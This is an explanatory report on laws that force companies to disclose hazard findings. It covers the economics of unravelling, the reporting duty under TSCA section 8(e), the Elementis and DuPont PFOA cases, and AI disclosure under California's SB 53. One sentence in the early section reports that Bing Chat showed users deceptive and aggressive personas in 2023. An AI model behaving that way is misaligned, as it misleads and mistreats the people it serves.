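# Laws that force companies to disclose hazards they have found: chemicals, drug trials, adverse events and AI

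## Why companies withhold hazard findings and what a legal duty changes

A hazard disclosure law requires a company to tell a government agency, the public or both what it has learned about the dangers of its own product. Such laws exist because the maker of a product usually learns of a danger first, since it runs the laboratory tests, pays for the clinical trials and receives the complaints. A hazard finding is information the company holds from one of these sources that suggests its product may cause serious harm. Chemical makers and drug companies have had disclosure duties for decades. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, imposed such a duty on companies that train the most capable AI models.

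In the United States, two agencies run the older systems. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pollution and, under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, most industrial and household chemicals, from solvents and dyes to the materials in toys and furniture. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a history from the association of former EPA staff, explains that the act gave the agency broad power to gather information and demand tests, but did not require companies to submit test data when they notified it of a new chemical. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is in a stronger position because it decides whether a drug may be sold, after reviewing the maker's trials. It also monitors drugs and medical devices once patients use them. The FDA therefore starts with extensive data on every new drug, while the EPA has often started with almost none on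 a new chemical and depended on what companies sent later.

Legislatures tend to pass disclosure laws only after a scandal. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economics by Dranove and Jin (2010), gives a reason that goes back to the political scientist James Q. Wilson. The benefits of such laws are spread thinly over millions of consumers, while the costs fall on a few sellers, who have strong reason to resist. Upton Sinclair's exposé of the meat trade helped bring about the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, and the birth defects caused by the sleeping pill thalidomide led to the drug amendments of 1962.

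### Three ways a hazard stays hidden

The simplest way for a company to withhold a hazard finding is to keep it in its own files. Congress had this in mind when it wrote the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), because manufacturers had been slow to reveal what they knew about chemicals such as vinyl chloride, which gave workers a rare liver cancer. Section 8(e) of the act requires companies to tell the EPA immediately about any new information that points to a substantial risk, in a report called a substantial-risk notice.

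A company can also run several studies and publish only the ones with favorable results. In 2004, New York's attorney general accused the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine of doing this. Even if every published paper is accurate, together they can give a false picture. This distortion is called publication bias. The remedy is to make companies enter each trial in a public register before or soon after it begins (trial registration) and later post a summary of what it found (results reporting).

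Sometimes a harm appears when a product is in use, and the company doesn't pass on the reports it receives from doctors and customers. The remedy is a legal duty to forward reports of adverse events, which are harms that follow the use of a drug or device, whether or not the product caused them. AI has already produced a case in which the public learned little beyond the misbehaviour itself. When Microsoft launched its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users encountered deceptive and aggressive personas, but the company never published a report on the episode, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025).

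### Why silence should undo itself

Companies have a motive to withhold hazard findings because bad news about a product's risks lowers demand and the price they can charge, as Polinsky and Shavell (2006) point out in a draft of *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Yet a well-known argument in economics, called unravelling, holds that companies in a working market will end up disclosing despite this motive, so no disclosure law is necessary.

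In a simple example, four companies sell electric heaters with different fire rates. A heater that never caused a fire would be worth $100 to a buyer, and a fire costs the owner $10,000, so each fire per 10,000 heaters lowers a heater's value by $1. Buyers know that all four kinds are on sale in equal numbers, but not which company sells which. Each company knows its own fire rate and can prove it for free, and none can lie.

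| Maker | Fires per 10,000 heaters | Worth to a buyer who knows the risk | Price if silent once every safer maker has spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | $96 | $48 |
| B | 54 | $46 | $32 |
| C | 70 | $30 | $25 |
| D | 80 | $20 | $20 |

If no maker publishes its risk figure, buyers pay $48, the value of an average heater. That suits B, C and D, but A gets $48 less than its heater is worth, so it publishes. Buyers then know that a silent maker must be B, C or D, and they offer the average for those three, $32. B's heater is worth $46, so B publishes as well. The price of a silent maker's heater drops to $25, and C publishes too because its heater is worth $30. Only D is still silent, so buyers can work out its risk.

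Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the argument holds even without competitors. His example is a lone seller whose box may hold anything from no apples to 100. If he announces "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying seven. A seller can always prove his exact quality and collect the price that goes with it, so he will never accept less for being vague. If sellers of two different qualities made the same vague statement, buyers would pay a price between what the two products are worth, and the better seller would earn more by being exact. He therefore discloses his quality, and anyone still being vague must have the worse product.

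*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who may conceal any fact about his product but may not misstate it. The customer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any fact he withholds is bad news, so the salesman does best by revealing everything that matters to the purchase.

Grossman concluded that when disclosure is free, a law requiring it adds nothing, and a broadly worded one may do harm because sellers who fear lawsuits will publish so much that buyers can no longer find the important facts. He warned readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly, because the theorem does not hold there.

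### Where the argument breaks down for hazards

Milgrom's argument depends heavily on an assumption he acknowledged, that the buyer can verify both each fact the salesman reports and the claim "I have reported everything I know." Nobody outside a chemical company can verify the second claim about its toxicology files. People know that heaters have a fire rate and can ask for it, but the buyer of a carpet treatment does not know that a rat study exists.

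The economist Ronald Dye worked out the consequences in 1985, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises the result: if some sellers may really be uninformed, sellers of bad products can hide among them. Suppose the market has eight heater makers, two of each kind, and only one of each pair has tested its product. The four untested makers have nothing to publish. The tested A and B still publish, but the tested C and D now do better by keeping quiet. Buyers see six heaters with no published results, worth $242 in total, and will pay about $40 for any one of them, whereas C and D would get only $30 and $20 if they published. The two worst findings therefore stay unpublished, even though every buyer has reasoned correctly.

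Grossman conceded in a footnote that a disclosure law is useful when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the countless possible defects of a house. That describes most hazard findings fairly well. It describes AI models used only inside the company that developed them even better, because outsiders have no product to examine. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that disclosure would let independent observers spot weaknesses that developers overlook.

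Real people are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had experimental subjects play a simple disclosure game. Subjects with private information revealed the good and withheld the bad, and many recipients were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback. People rarely get such feedback about hazards, since a cancer may appear decades after exposure. *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (2021) reports a test outside the laboratory, using 12,301 job applications that varied what employers learned about the applicant's degree result, and its findings do not support unravelling either. People might be warier when lives are in danger, which was not the case in either study, but film-goers make the same mistake with money at stake. According to Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014),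 in *Disclosure*, films that studios release without showing them to critics do better at first than films that critics have seen and mostly panned.

Cost is another weak point. Suppose that publishing a fire rate costs a maker $20 per heater. A still gains by disclosing, because it keeps $76 instead of the $48 it would get by staying silent. B would keep only $26, less than the $32 it gets by staying silent with C and D, so only A discloses. The model also assumes that the cost is the same for every maker, which makes disclosure look more attractive than it is. A company that reports a hazard may face lawsuits, a recall and a regulator's questions, and these grow with the seriousness of the finding, so disclosure costs most for the makers with the most serious hazards to report. Participants in a workshop on AI risk made a similar complaint in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) and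 suggested safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that disclose.

Even the safest maker may prefer to stay silent if speaking would alarm buyers about the whole industry. If nobody had heard of heaters causing fires, all four would sell for $100, and A, the safest, would lose $4 a heater by publishing. Dranove and Jin explain the long silence of cigarette manufacturers similarly, arguing that even a firm with a less harmful brand did not want to raise the subject of harm.

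Readers also have limited attention. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable items and omits the rest. A wary buyer expects this and is not misled on average, but never learns what was omitted. A doctor with time to read only three of ten papers is in much the same position, and is even worse off if she doesn't know the other seven exist.

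Finally, unravelling depends on what buyers will pay, and the people a product harms are often not its buyers. If a heater burned down the neighbour's house instead of its owner's, a selfish buyer would pay $100 for any of the four, and no maker would gain by revealing its fire rate. The scandals behind TSCA were largely of this kind. Auer and colleagues list chemicals used in electrical equipment that turned up in fish across the country, a flame retardant that got into animal feed and poisoned people and cattle in Michigan, and mercury in the fish people ate at Minamata in Japan. None of the victims had chosen those products, so their caution could not affect the price.

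### What a legal duty adds, and its five parts

A legal duty to disclose penalizes companies for hiding hazards when the market does not. In the market of eight makers, D earns about $20 more per heater by hiding its finding, so a law will move a purely self-interested D only if breaking it costs more than that, after allowing for the chance of never getting caught. A duty to report does not by itself reveal that a study exists, so the agency knows no more than the buyers did. Trial registration addresses this by making the company announce the trial before it knows the result, so anyone can see when a result is missing. A duty to disclose also has a drawback, since the published version of Polinsky and Shavell's paper (2012) shows that firms learn more about their products' risks when the law lets them keep bad news to themselves.

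Any disclosure duty has five parts. The trigger is the condition that requires a company to report. Under TSCA, it is information that indicates a substantial risk; for a trial register, it is the start of a trial, whatever the results. If the trigger leaves much to judgement, the company can decide that its own finding need not be reported, while a very broad trigger risks the excessive paperwork that worried Grossman. The deadline sets how long the company may wait to report.

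The recipient may be an agency, a public register or some narrower body. Participants at the AI workshop favoured sharing general insights widely and giving detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies, because the details could help someone cause the harm. Publication covers what the recipient passes on to everyone else. This depends largely on confidential business information, the parts of a report that a company asks the agency to withhold. The EPA has to both inform the public and protect trade secrets, and Auer and colleagues note that many people involved thought industry's claims to secrecy were unreasonably broad. As late as March 2016, even state officials could not see the confidential material the agency had collected under TSCA. The last part is the penalty for reporting late, falsely or not at all.

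### When a duty has worked

A disclosure duty has worked if companies reported the findings they held, people outside the company could use the reports, and decisions or behaviour then changed. A duty can easily meet one of these tests and fail another. For example, an agency may hold a complete set of reports under names and codes that no outsider can interpret. A large number of reports is weak evidence that companies disclosed what they held, because nobody knows how many findings they did not report.

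Whether people can use a report often depends on who interprets it for them. The US Hazard Communication Standard requires chemical makers and importers to pass hazard information to employers and workers. Legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, cited by Loewenstein and colleagues, observes that the rule seems to affect employers' decisions more than workers', and to have more effect where a union can make sense of the technical detail.

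The evidence that disclosure changes behaviour is mixed. One review of about 400 articles on warning labels, which Loewenstein and colleagues also cite, found no measurable effect on what users did. Disclosure had a better result with salad dressing. Makers of the fattier kinds left the fat content off their labels until a law required them to print it, and their sales then fell. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when disclosure does good, it is often because producers have changed their conduct rather than because consumers have read anything. A legal duty may therefore have some effect even if hardly anyone reads the disclosures. Counting reports would miss this effect, because a company that expects to have to report a hazard may redesign the product before there is anything to report.

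## The duty to report a finding: how TSCA section 8(e) works

While Congress was considering TSCA, witnesses alleged that industry groups had withheld cancer findings on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, and on another chemical, bis(chloromethyl)ether. Andrea Hricko of the Health Research Group told a Senate subcommittee in 1975 that, without a reporting law, the government had to rely on "corporate good will" to learn that workers exposed to bis(chloromethyl)ether were dying of lung cancer. According to *In re Elementis Chromium, Inc* (2015), a ruling by the EPA's own Environmental Appeals Board, Congress wrote section 8(e) in response to this testimony. The reporting duty took effect on 1 January 1977, and the EPA did not have to issue a regulation first.

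### The statute phrase by phrase

Section 8(e) is one sentence long. It requires a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless the company actually knows that the EPA is already adequately informed. Almost every phrase needs interpreting, which the EPA did in a 1978 policy statement, a 1991 guide published alongside a voluntary audit programme, and revised guidance in 2003. The guidance does not bind companies, but it can constrain the EPA, as the Elementis case showed.

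Anyone who manufactures, imports, processes or distributes a chemical commercially has a duty to report. Small firms are not exempt, and neither are chemicals that are still in research or made only for export. A contract laboratory that discovers a hazard doesn't have to report it, because the laboratory doesn't trade in the chemical. Its client has to report it instead. A company that has stopped making a chemical doesn't have to report either, according to the EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991). The act doesn't cover pesticides, tobacco, food, drugs or cosmetics.

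A company "obtains information" as soon as any officer or employee who can appreciate its significance receives it, even in a draft report or a phone call. The company is also responsible for what a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to know. It does not have to search its files, but negligence or deliberate avoidance of information is no excuse, according to the EPA's frequent questions page, *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*.

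The phrase "reasonably supports the conclusion" sets a fairly low standard of evidence. In 1978 the EPA told companies not to wait for conclusive evidence, as long as what they had could "reliably ascribe the effect to the chemical." The duty to report doesn't depend on anyone having been hurt, a study being complete, or the company having carried out a risk assessment. But section 8(e) creates no duty to test, so a company that has never studied its chemical may have nothing to report. If the EPA wants tests, it has to use another part of the act.

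Whether a risk is "substantial" depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The more serious the effect, the less its likelihood matters. For cancer, birth defects and damage to the nervous system, the EPA treats a chemical's presence in commerce as enough evidence of exposure. For ordinary poisoning, the EPA uses the swallowed dose that kills half the test animals. If that dose is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report the result regardless of exposure. Between 50 and 500 milligrams, the decision depends on how much contact people are likely to have with the chemical, and above 500 the result is not normally reportable. The company may not weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the risk.

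A finding about exposure can also be reportable. If a manufacturer tests its workers' blood and finds higher levels of a toxin than the EPA was aware of, it should report that, even though the toxin's effects are already known.

"Immediately" meant within 15 working days under the 1978 policy, and since 2003 it has meant within 30 calendar days. The EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*, its current instructions for companies, allows 90 days to report non-emergency contamination but requires a phone call at once in an emergency. A company that misses the deadline must still report, and the Environmental Appeals Board held that each further day without a report is a new violation.

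Section 8(e) makes an exception for what the EPA already knows. The EPA considers itself informed of anything in its own studies, in the open scientific literature, in formal publications by other federal agencies, and in reports that companies must send it under other laws. An unpublished report to a different agency does not count, and neither does a voluntary notice marked "For Your Information". The EPA has cited companies for non-compliance when they sent reportable findings on time under that heading. The exception also covers studies that only corroborate a well-established harm.

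### From a rat study to a public notice

Suppose a company sells a solvent and pays a contract laboratory to feed it to rats for two years. After one year, the laboratory examines 100 rats and finds benign liver tumours in nine of the 50 that ate the solvent and one of the 50 that didn't. It phones the company's toxicologist with the results on 3 March.

The deadline runs from that call because she can appreciate what the result means. The law applies to individuals as well as firms, so she also has her own duty to report. She can meet it by giving a designated supervisor the full facts, if the company has a working procedure for such reports and has told its staff about it. The procedure must explain what employees have to report, how to report it, and the federal penalties for failing to do so. The company must also tell her whether it will notify the EPA and, if not, that the law protects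 her right to go to the agency herself. The managers who run the procedure remain personally liable, and if a company has no procedure, all its employees do.

The managers must report the finding even though the tumours are benign, the animals are rats, the study is only half finished, and few people may ever touch the solvent. Benign tumours count when the increase is statistically or biologically significant, because they can turn malignant or be dangerous in themselves. Here, chance alone would produce a difference this large in less than 2% of studies. The EPA tells companies not to judge how relevant an animal result is to people, and for cancer it presumes that people are exposed.

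The managers can therefore stay silent only if the finding adds nothing to what the EPA knows. In its 1991 guide, the EPA told companies to compare a new result with earlier ones by route of exposure, dose, species, strain, severity and time to onset. In 2003 it added the animals' sex to the list and exempted findings that substantially duplicate or confirm a well-established serious effect. The answers below apply these factors, and the examples the EPA published in 1993, to the solvent.

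| What published research had already established | Report the new tumours? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No tumours in any animal | Yes | The effect is new |
| The same tumours in mice | Yes | Different species |
| The same tumours in rats that had the solvent on their skin | Yes | Different route |
| The same tumours in rats that ate it, but only after two years | Yes | Earlier onset |
| The same tumours in rats that ate it, but only at a much higher dose | Yes | Lower dose |
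| The same tumours in the same kind of rats, by the same route, just as early and at the same or a lower dose | No | Corroborates a known effect |

If the finding is reportable, the company has until 2 April to notify the EPA. Under the 1978 policy it would have had until 24 March. It cannot wait for the second year of the study before notifying, and it must send any significant later results within 30 days of obtaining them. The substantial-risk notice identifies the chemical and the person reporting, summarises the harmful effects and gives the source of the data. The EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request*, which justifies the paperwork the duty creates, estimates that a company spends about 50 hours on each notice, mostly reviewing the data and deciding whether to report.

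If the company doesn't want competitors to know which solvent it has tested, it can mark parts of the notice as confidential business information. It must then file electronically and supply a second copy with those parts removed. Congress tightened the rules in 2016. A company must now justify most claims, and to conceal a chemical's identity it must provide a generic name that describes the structure. The EPA must review certain claims and decide whether they are valid, whereas in 1991 it typically did not check the copies that companies had edited for the public.

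The law does not let companies keep health and safety studies secret, apart from details that would reveal how they make a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. The EPA maintains that the chemical's name is part of the study. A report that an unnamed substance gives rats tumours is of little use to a worker who wants to know what they are handling. The company may have a better case for hiding its own name. If it makes no confidentiality claim, the EPA puts the notice in ChemView, its public database, without asking the company again.

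EPA staff spend about seven hours on each electronic notice, including the first review and any questions. The EPA describes this review as a screening, not a risk assessment. The reviewer considers the data in the notice without looking at other toxicity studies or at how many people encounter the chemical. The result helps the agency decide whether to examine the chemical more closely or refer the matter to another office or agency, such as the one responsible for workplace safety. A notice does not oblige the EPA to regulate anything. Until October 1990, the EPA also wrote a public "status report" on each notice with its preliminary evaluation. It then switched to public summaries that described the findings but left out the evaluation.

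### How the exception defeated the rule in the Elementis case

Elementis Chromium makes chromium chemicals, including hexavalent chromium, which studies of workers had linked to lung cancer for half a century. Manufacturers began upgrading their plants in the 1950s to reduce the dust, and it was less clear how much danger remained in the modern plants. In 1998 a trade group to which Elementis belonged hired the epidemiologist Kenneth Mundt to study four modernised plants in the United States and Germany. The group worried that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, would lower the legal exposure limit. Mundt found an increase in lung cancer deaths among the workers with the highest cumulative exposure.

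Elementis received Mundt's final report on 8 October 2002. Joel Barnhart, the company official who reviewed it, decided that Elementis did not have to send it to the EPA because it showed no effect that was especially unexpected or much greater than expected. He did not consult the statute, the guidance or his colleagues. Elementis also did not send the study to OSHA, which had an open request for this kind of data. Over the next few years, the company repeatedly criticised OSHA for relying on an earlier study by Herman Gibb, an EPA scientist, but did not mention that Elementis had a newer one. The EPA learned of Mundt's study from the *Washington Post* in 2006 and obtained it by subpoena in November 2008.

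In 2013 an administrative law judge fined Elementis $2,571,800 for 2,211 days of violation. She had raised the penalty by 10% because she thought the company had acted in bad faith. Elementis appealed, and in March 2015 the Environmental Appeals Board cancelled the fine.

The Board rejected most of the company's arguments. Elementis claimed that the EPA had sued too late because the duty to inform "immediately" could be broken only once, in 2002, which started a five-year time limit. The Board replied that the duty continued until the EPA had the information. Elementis also claimed that the only reportable part of the 153-page study was the sentence stating that lung cancer had increased, which told the EPA nothing new. The Board disagreed because data and methods are what support a conclusion, and because Congress had rejected a version of section 8(e) that would have required companies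 to report only the risk itself. When Elementis warned that a duty to submit confirmatory studies would discourage companies from commissioning them, the Board answered that Congress had created any such disincentive. It found that Elementis had broken the law if judged on the words of the statute alone.

The company won because of the exemption for corroborating information. Mundt had found a statistically significant increase in lung cancer only at a cumulative exposure about 20 times higher than the lowest level at which Gibb had found one. Under the test in the guidance, this looked like a known effect at a higher dose, the case in the last row of the table.

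The EPA's enforcement lawyers first argued that Mundt's workers had really received a lower dose, because they had breathed weaker concentrations over more years. But the lawyers' own experts conceded that Gibb's study showed an effect at a much lower cumulative dose. Gibb, who had left the agency, testified for Elementis alongside Mundt and called the use of average exposures "a perversion" of the data. After the judge found the theory unproven, the lawyers argued more broadly that Mundt had shown a cancer risk persisted in modernised plants, and that his data reduced the uncertainty about how that risk rises with exposure. The judge had ruled for the EPA on similar grounds, noting that Mundt's study had better information on exposure and smoking.

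The Board held that information did not have to be reported just because it was new or more accurate. The guidance exempted a study unless it showed harm "of a more serious degree or a different kind" than researchers had already established. Everyone agreed that chromium causes lung cancer, the harm in this case. How many workers would get it at a given exposure was a question of risk, but the EPA had written the exemption in terms of harmful effects. The Board admitted that the agency used "corroborative" strangely. The agency does not count a rat study that confirms a mouse study as corroborative, because the species is different, but it does count a second mouse study that finds only benign tumours where the first found malignant ones. Still, the Board ruled that a company could not be punished for conduct that the EPA's published guidance allowed.

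The Board's reading of the guidance as written is hard to fault, even though it helped a company whose official had never looked at the document. The EPA, though, had the better argument about the law's purpose. Four of the five scientists who testified thought the study would be valuable for estimating the risk. Withholding it may have done little harm, because when a public interest group eventually gave the study to OSHA, the agency declined to rely on it, partly because it had arrived late and partly because it would add little about low exposures. But the exemption applies far beyond chromium. Regulators need studies of how many workers are still getting ill to decide how much dust to allow in a factory, yet once a chemical's harm is well established, its maker can withhold such a study unless it shows something worse than the EPA knew or an exposure the EPA did not suspect.

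The statute does not require so wide an exemption, as the Board pointed out, and the EPA could narrow it by changing its guidance. The EPA has acknowledged that its guidance is out of date and planned to release a consolidated draft for public comment in 2026, after the manufacturer 3M told it that parts of the guidance were confusing. It named two subjects that the draft would clarify, neither of which was the exemption for corroborating studies: results from newer test methods, and the levels of hazard and exposure at which companies should report contamination.

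## What section 8(e) brought to light and what it missed

Companies sent the EPA 25,222 initial notices under section 8(e) between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, according to the latest edition of *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, the document in which the agency justifies the paperwork. That averages about 500 a year, but about two in five came from a single amnesty in the 1990s. Figures in an earlier edition can be used to separate the amnesty notices from the rest.

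| How the notices arrived | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notices, January 1977 to November 2013 | about 8,750 | about 240 |
| Compliance Audit Program, 1991 to 1996 | about 10,500 | one-off |
| Ordinary notices, November 2013 to December 2025 | about 5,970 | about 490 |

### Why so few companies report

From 2022 to 2024, the EPA received an average of 552 notices a year from about 35 companies, or roughly 16 each. Small firms have the same duty to report, but most notices report toxicity tests, which the EPA says larger companies can better afford. The agency estimates that the burden on most small firms is "effectively zero".

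If that explanation is right, the notices mainly provide information about the chemicals of companies that test. A company that sends 16 notices a year may simply be more careful than a competitor that sends none.

The cost of testing is probably only part of the explanation, though. The duty also applies to illnesses among workers and to contamination, and a firm can learn of these without paying for a rat study. Companies have reported worker deaths and injuries, according to Auer and colleagues. Many firms that never test must come across such information, so 35 looks low. Some may not know about the duty, and others may decide that what they have isn't serious enough to report. The best evidence of how much goes unreported comes from the one occasion when the EPA persuaded companies to go back through their files.

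### The Compliance Audit Program

By 1990, several enforcement cases had shown the EPA that some companies were not reporting serious findings. These companies had seen tumours or birth defects in test animals, weighed them against everything else they knew about the chemical, and concluded that there was no real danger to people. The EPA held that they should have reported the findings first. Companies complained that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law. They also argued that its penalties discouraged them from auditing old studies, because a company that found an unreported study would have to admit to years of violation.

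The EPA denied changing its interpretation, but in February 1991 it offered companies a one-time deal that limited their penalties. *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) set out the terms. A company that signed up would search its files and submit whatever it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to $1 million in total. In return, the EPA would not seek any further civil penalty for reporting those studies late. The agency warned companies that did not sign up that it intended to pursue violations actively.

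These penalties were low. The legal maximum was then $25,000 for each day of violation, so a company could settle its failure to report a ten-year-old animal study for less than one day's maximum fine. Companies with many studies to report got even better terms, because they reached the ceiling with the 167th animal study and could report any number of others at no extra cost.

The first version asked companies to agree that every study they submitted was a violation of the law. After hearing from industry, the EPA softened this in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (April 1991). Companies would now neither admit nor deny a violation, and everything they sent would count as a single prior offence if the EPA later caught them in a violation. The agency also gave them more time and promised a guide to what they had to report. It said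 it did not want companies to treat a "data dump" as the safest course.

The 123 companies that took part finished submitting toxicity studies in October 1992. The other half of the audit covered chemicals that had escaped into the environment. Participants raised so many questions about which leaks and spills they had to report that the EPA withdrew that part of its guidance and postponed the work. The EPA ended the programme in May 1996 and announced the settlements that October.

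The audit produced about 10,500 submissions, or 55% of the 19,250 notices that the EPA had received by November 2013. Even if the other 8,750 had all arrived before the audit began, companies would still have had more left to submit than they had already sent in. At that point the duty to report had been in force for 14 years, and the law nominally carried heavy penalties.

Not all of these submissions were overdue, because the terms encouraged companies to send anything doubtful. The EPA could still seek full penalties if a company withheld a study it had wrongly judged not reportable, whereas sending an animal study cost at most $6,000. On the other hand, the total includes only what the 123 companies that volunteered found and chose to send.

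Some of the failure to report was probably due to honest confusion. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*, a legal manual from 1994, the EPA started the audit after realising that it and industry had never shared an understanding of what companies had to report. Confusion is a fair defence for not reporting contamination, since the EPA did not finish rewriting its guidance on that until 2003. The defence is weaker for tumours and birth defects, because the EPA had already told companies in its 1978 policy not to wait for conclusive evidence.

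The amnesty worked because it made searching the files less risky for companies. Before 1991, a company that searched could only turn up liabilities that the EPA would probably never have discovered. The audit made the cost of those liabilities known and affordable. However, a regulator can't offer amnesties often, because companies that expect another one have a reason to wait for it. Joining also didn't guarantee that a company would hand over everything important. DuPont took part and settled with the EPA in October 1996, but it still had not reported what it knew about a chemical called PFOA.

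### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont had used PFOA, a detergent-like chemical also known as C8, since 1951 for its Teflon products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. It bought the chemical from 3M. In March 1981, 3M warned DuPont that researchers had seen what looked like damage to the eye lenses of rat pups in a study of PFOA, which raised the possibility that the chemical caused birth defects. Later studies could not reproduce the eye defect.

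That spring, DuPont recorded the results of blood tests on eight pregnant employees. One had 0.078 parts per million of PFOA in her blood. She gave birth to a normal child in April, and the blood in the umbilical cord contained 0.055 parts per million, so the chemical had passed from mother to fetus. In March 1982, DuPont told the EPA that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats but did not mention that it had seen the same in a woman.

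DuPont also tested the public water supplies of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio, and found PFOA in samples from March and June 1984. In 1988, tap water from the home of a DuPont employee who was reporting the test results contained 2.2 parts per billion. In June 1991, DuPont set its own guideline for drinking water at 1 part per billion, a level it expected to have no effect on people exposed around the clock. Tap water from homes in Lubeck contained 3.8 and 3.9 parts per billion that year. DuPont had meanwhile bought the local water district's wells, and the district had drilled new ones 2.7 miles from the plant. Water from one of the new wells contained 2.4 parts per billion.

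These details come from the EPA's complaint against DuPont and from a memo by the agency's head of enforcement, Nakayama (2005), in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*. The complaint also shows how DuPont justified not reporting the PFOA in the water. In January 2000, one of its lawyers wrote to General Electric's plastics business that DuPont had considered whether it had to report PFOA in the environment and had decided that it did not. She gave four reasons, all amounting to a claim that the EPA already knew. One was that DuPont had mentioned in a 1990 letter to the agency's waste programme that the Lubeck wells contained PFOA.

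The EPA called this misleading. The 1990 letter had described the releases as past events and said that DuPont was buying the wells, which gave the impression that the problem was over. DuPont had not told the agency that PFOA levels in people's tap water were more than three times the company's own guideline. Any exemption for information a regulator already has carries this risk, because the company decides how much to tell the regulator.

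The EPA learned of DuPont's blood and water test results through someone else's lawsuit. Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, obtained the blood results from the company in September 2000 and the water results in October. DuPont sent neither to the EPA. Bilott sent the agency both on 6 March 2001, nearly 20 years after the blood tests. In 1997 the EPA had asked DuPont for all known toxicological information about PFOA, under the plant's hazardous waste permit, but DuPont's answer left out the results from the pregnant workers.

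The EPA filed its complaint in July 2004, more than three years after hearing from Bilott. That September, he sent the agency blood test results from 12 people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with a national average of about 5. During settlement talks, DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents. Most of the contents were not new to the EPA, but the agency found three rat studies from 1997 that DuPont should have reported.

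In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The company told the trade magazine ENR that the deal closed the matter "without any admission of liability" (*DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*). Most of the project money was for research into whether nine of DuPont's products broke down into PFOA. The tests proved harder than expected, and $1.5 million went to laboratory instruments for two universities instead (EPA, *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*).

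DuPont's penalty was the largest administrative penalty that the EPA had ever obtained under any law, but it was well below the theoretical maximum of $183.8 million that the agency had calculated for the blood results alone. The EPA settled for less partly because DuPont could argue that most of the violation was too old to punish, an argument that the EPA later defeated in the Elementis case. DuPont also argued that it had reported the rat data in 1982 and that the human results merely confirmed them. That was a poor excuse, because the EPA gives human data more weight than rat data, but the human evidence was thin, with only a single umbilical cord showing the transfer.

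The amnesty weakened the rest of the case. The EPA had issued letters, addenda and enforcement waivers to the companies in the audit while it reconsidered its guidance on contamination. DuPont claimed that these documents excused it from reporting the tap-water results, and the judge admitted to having "great difficulty making sense" of them. Nakayama feared that the EPA might recover nothing on the tap-water charge, so the agency agreed to seek penalties only for 1992 to 1996, which came to about $1 million. It sought nothing for later years, when people near the plant were still drinking the water.

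Bilott's documents led the EPA to begin a priority review of PFOA in September 2002. The EPA also issued orders requiring DuPont to supply its neighbours with clean water or water treatment, and it says information from the case helped shape them. The first order, in 2002, applied only above 150 parts per billion, a threshold set by a team working under a state order. That was 150 times DuPont's own guideline. The EPA cut the threshold to 0.5 parts per billion in 2006, 0.4 in 2009 and 0.07 in 2017. According to the *EPA PFAS Timeline* by EWG, an environmental advocacy group, the EPA also brokered a voluntary agreement in 2006 under which DuPont, 3M and other companies would phase out PFOA and a related chemical.

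The EPA's complaint seems to have led other companies to report more. Nakayama described a significant increase in section 8(e) notices after the filing, along with more voluntary submissions of less serious findings. He gave no numbers and was defending the settlement, but his claim fits what happened during the audit, when companies also reported more after the EPA made it riskier to stay silent.

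3M's own settlement followed in April 2006 and was much less adversarial. The company had agreed to audit 28 business units and facilities, and it disclosed the violations itself. It paid penalties negotiated in advance with the EPA for disclosures that did not qualify for leniency. These totaled $1,521,481 for 244 counts, or about $6,200 each, according to the EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006). The counts included late reports of substantial risks and other failures, such as not notifying the EPA of new chemicals. 3M neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. The audit produced previously unreported information about toxic substances in the environment.

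### What happened to the notices inside the EPA

After the PFOA case, DuPont did report on GenX, the chemical it introduced to replace PFOA. Between 2006 and 2013, it sent the EPA 16 notices about GenX, including animal studies that had found cancer and reproductive problems much like those linked to PFOA. The EPA made no announcement and took no action to protect the public. Journalists found the notices in the EPA's public database in 2016 and concluded that the agency did not appear to know they were there.

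The Intercept returned to the subject five years later in *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021), part of its series *EPA Exposed*. By then, the public couldn't look the notices up either. The EPA had posted 481 of them in ChemView in 2017 and 569 in 2018. From January 2019, it posted almost none, although companies sent in at least 1,240 over the next three years. These notices reported risks including brain damage, cancer in people and harm to honeybees.

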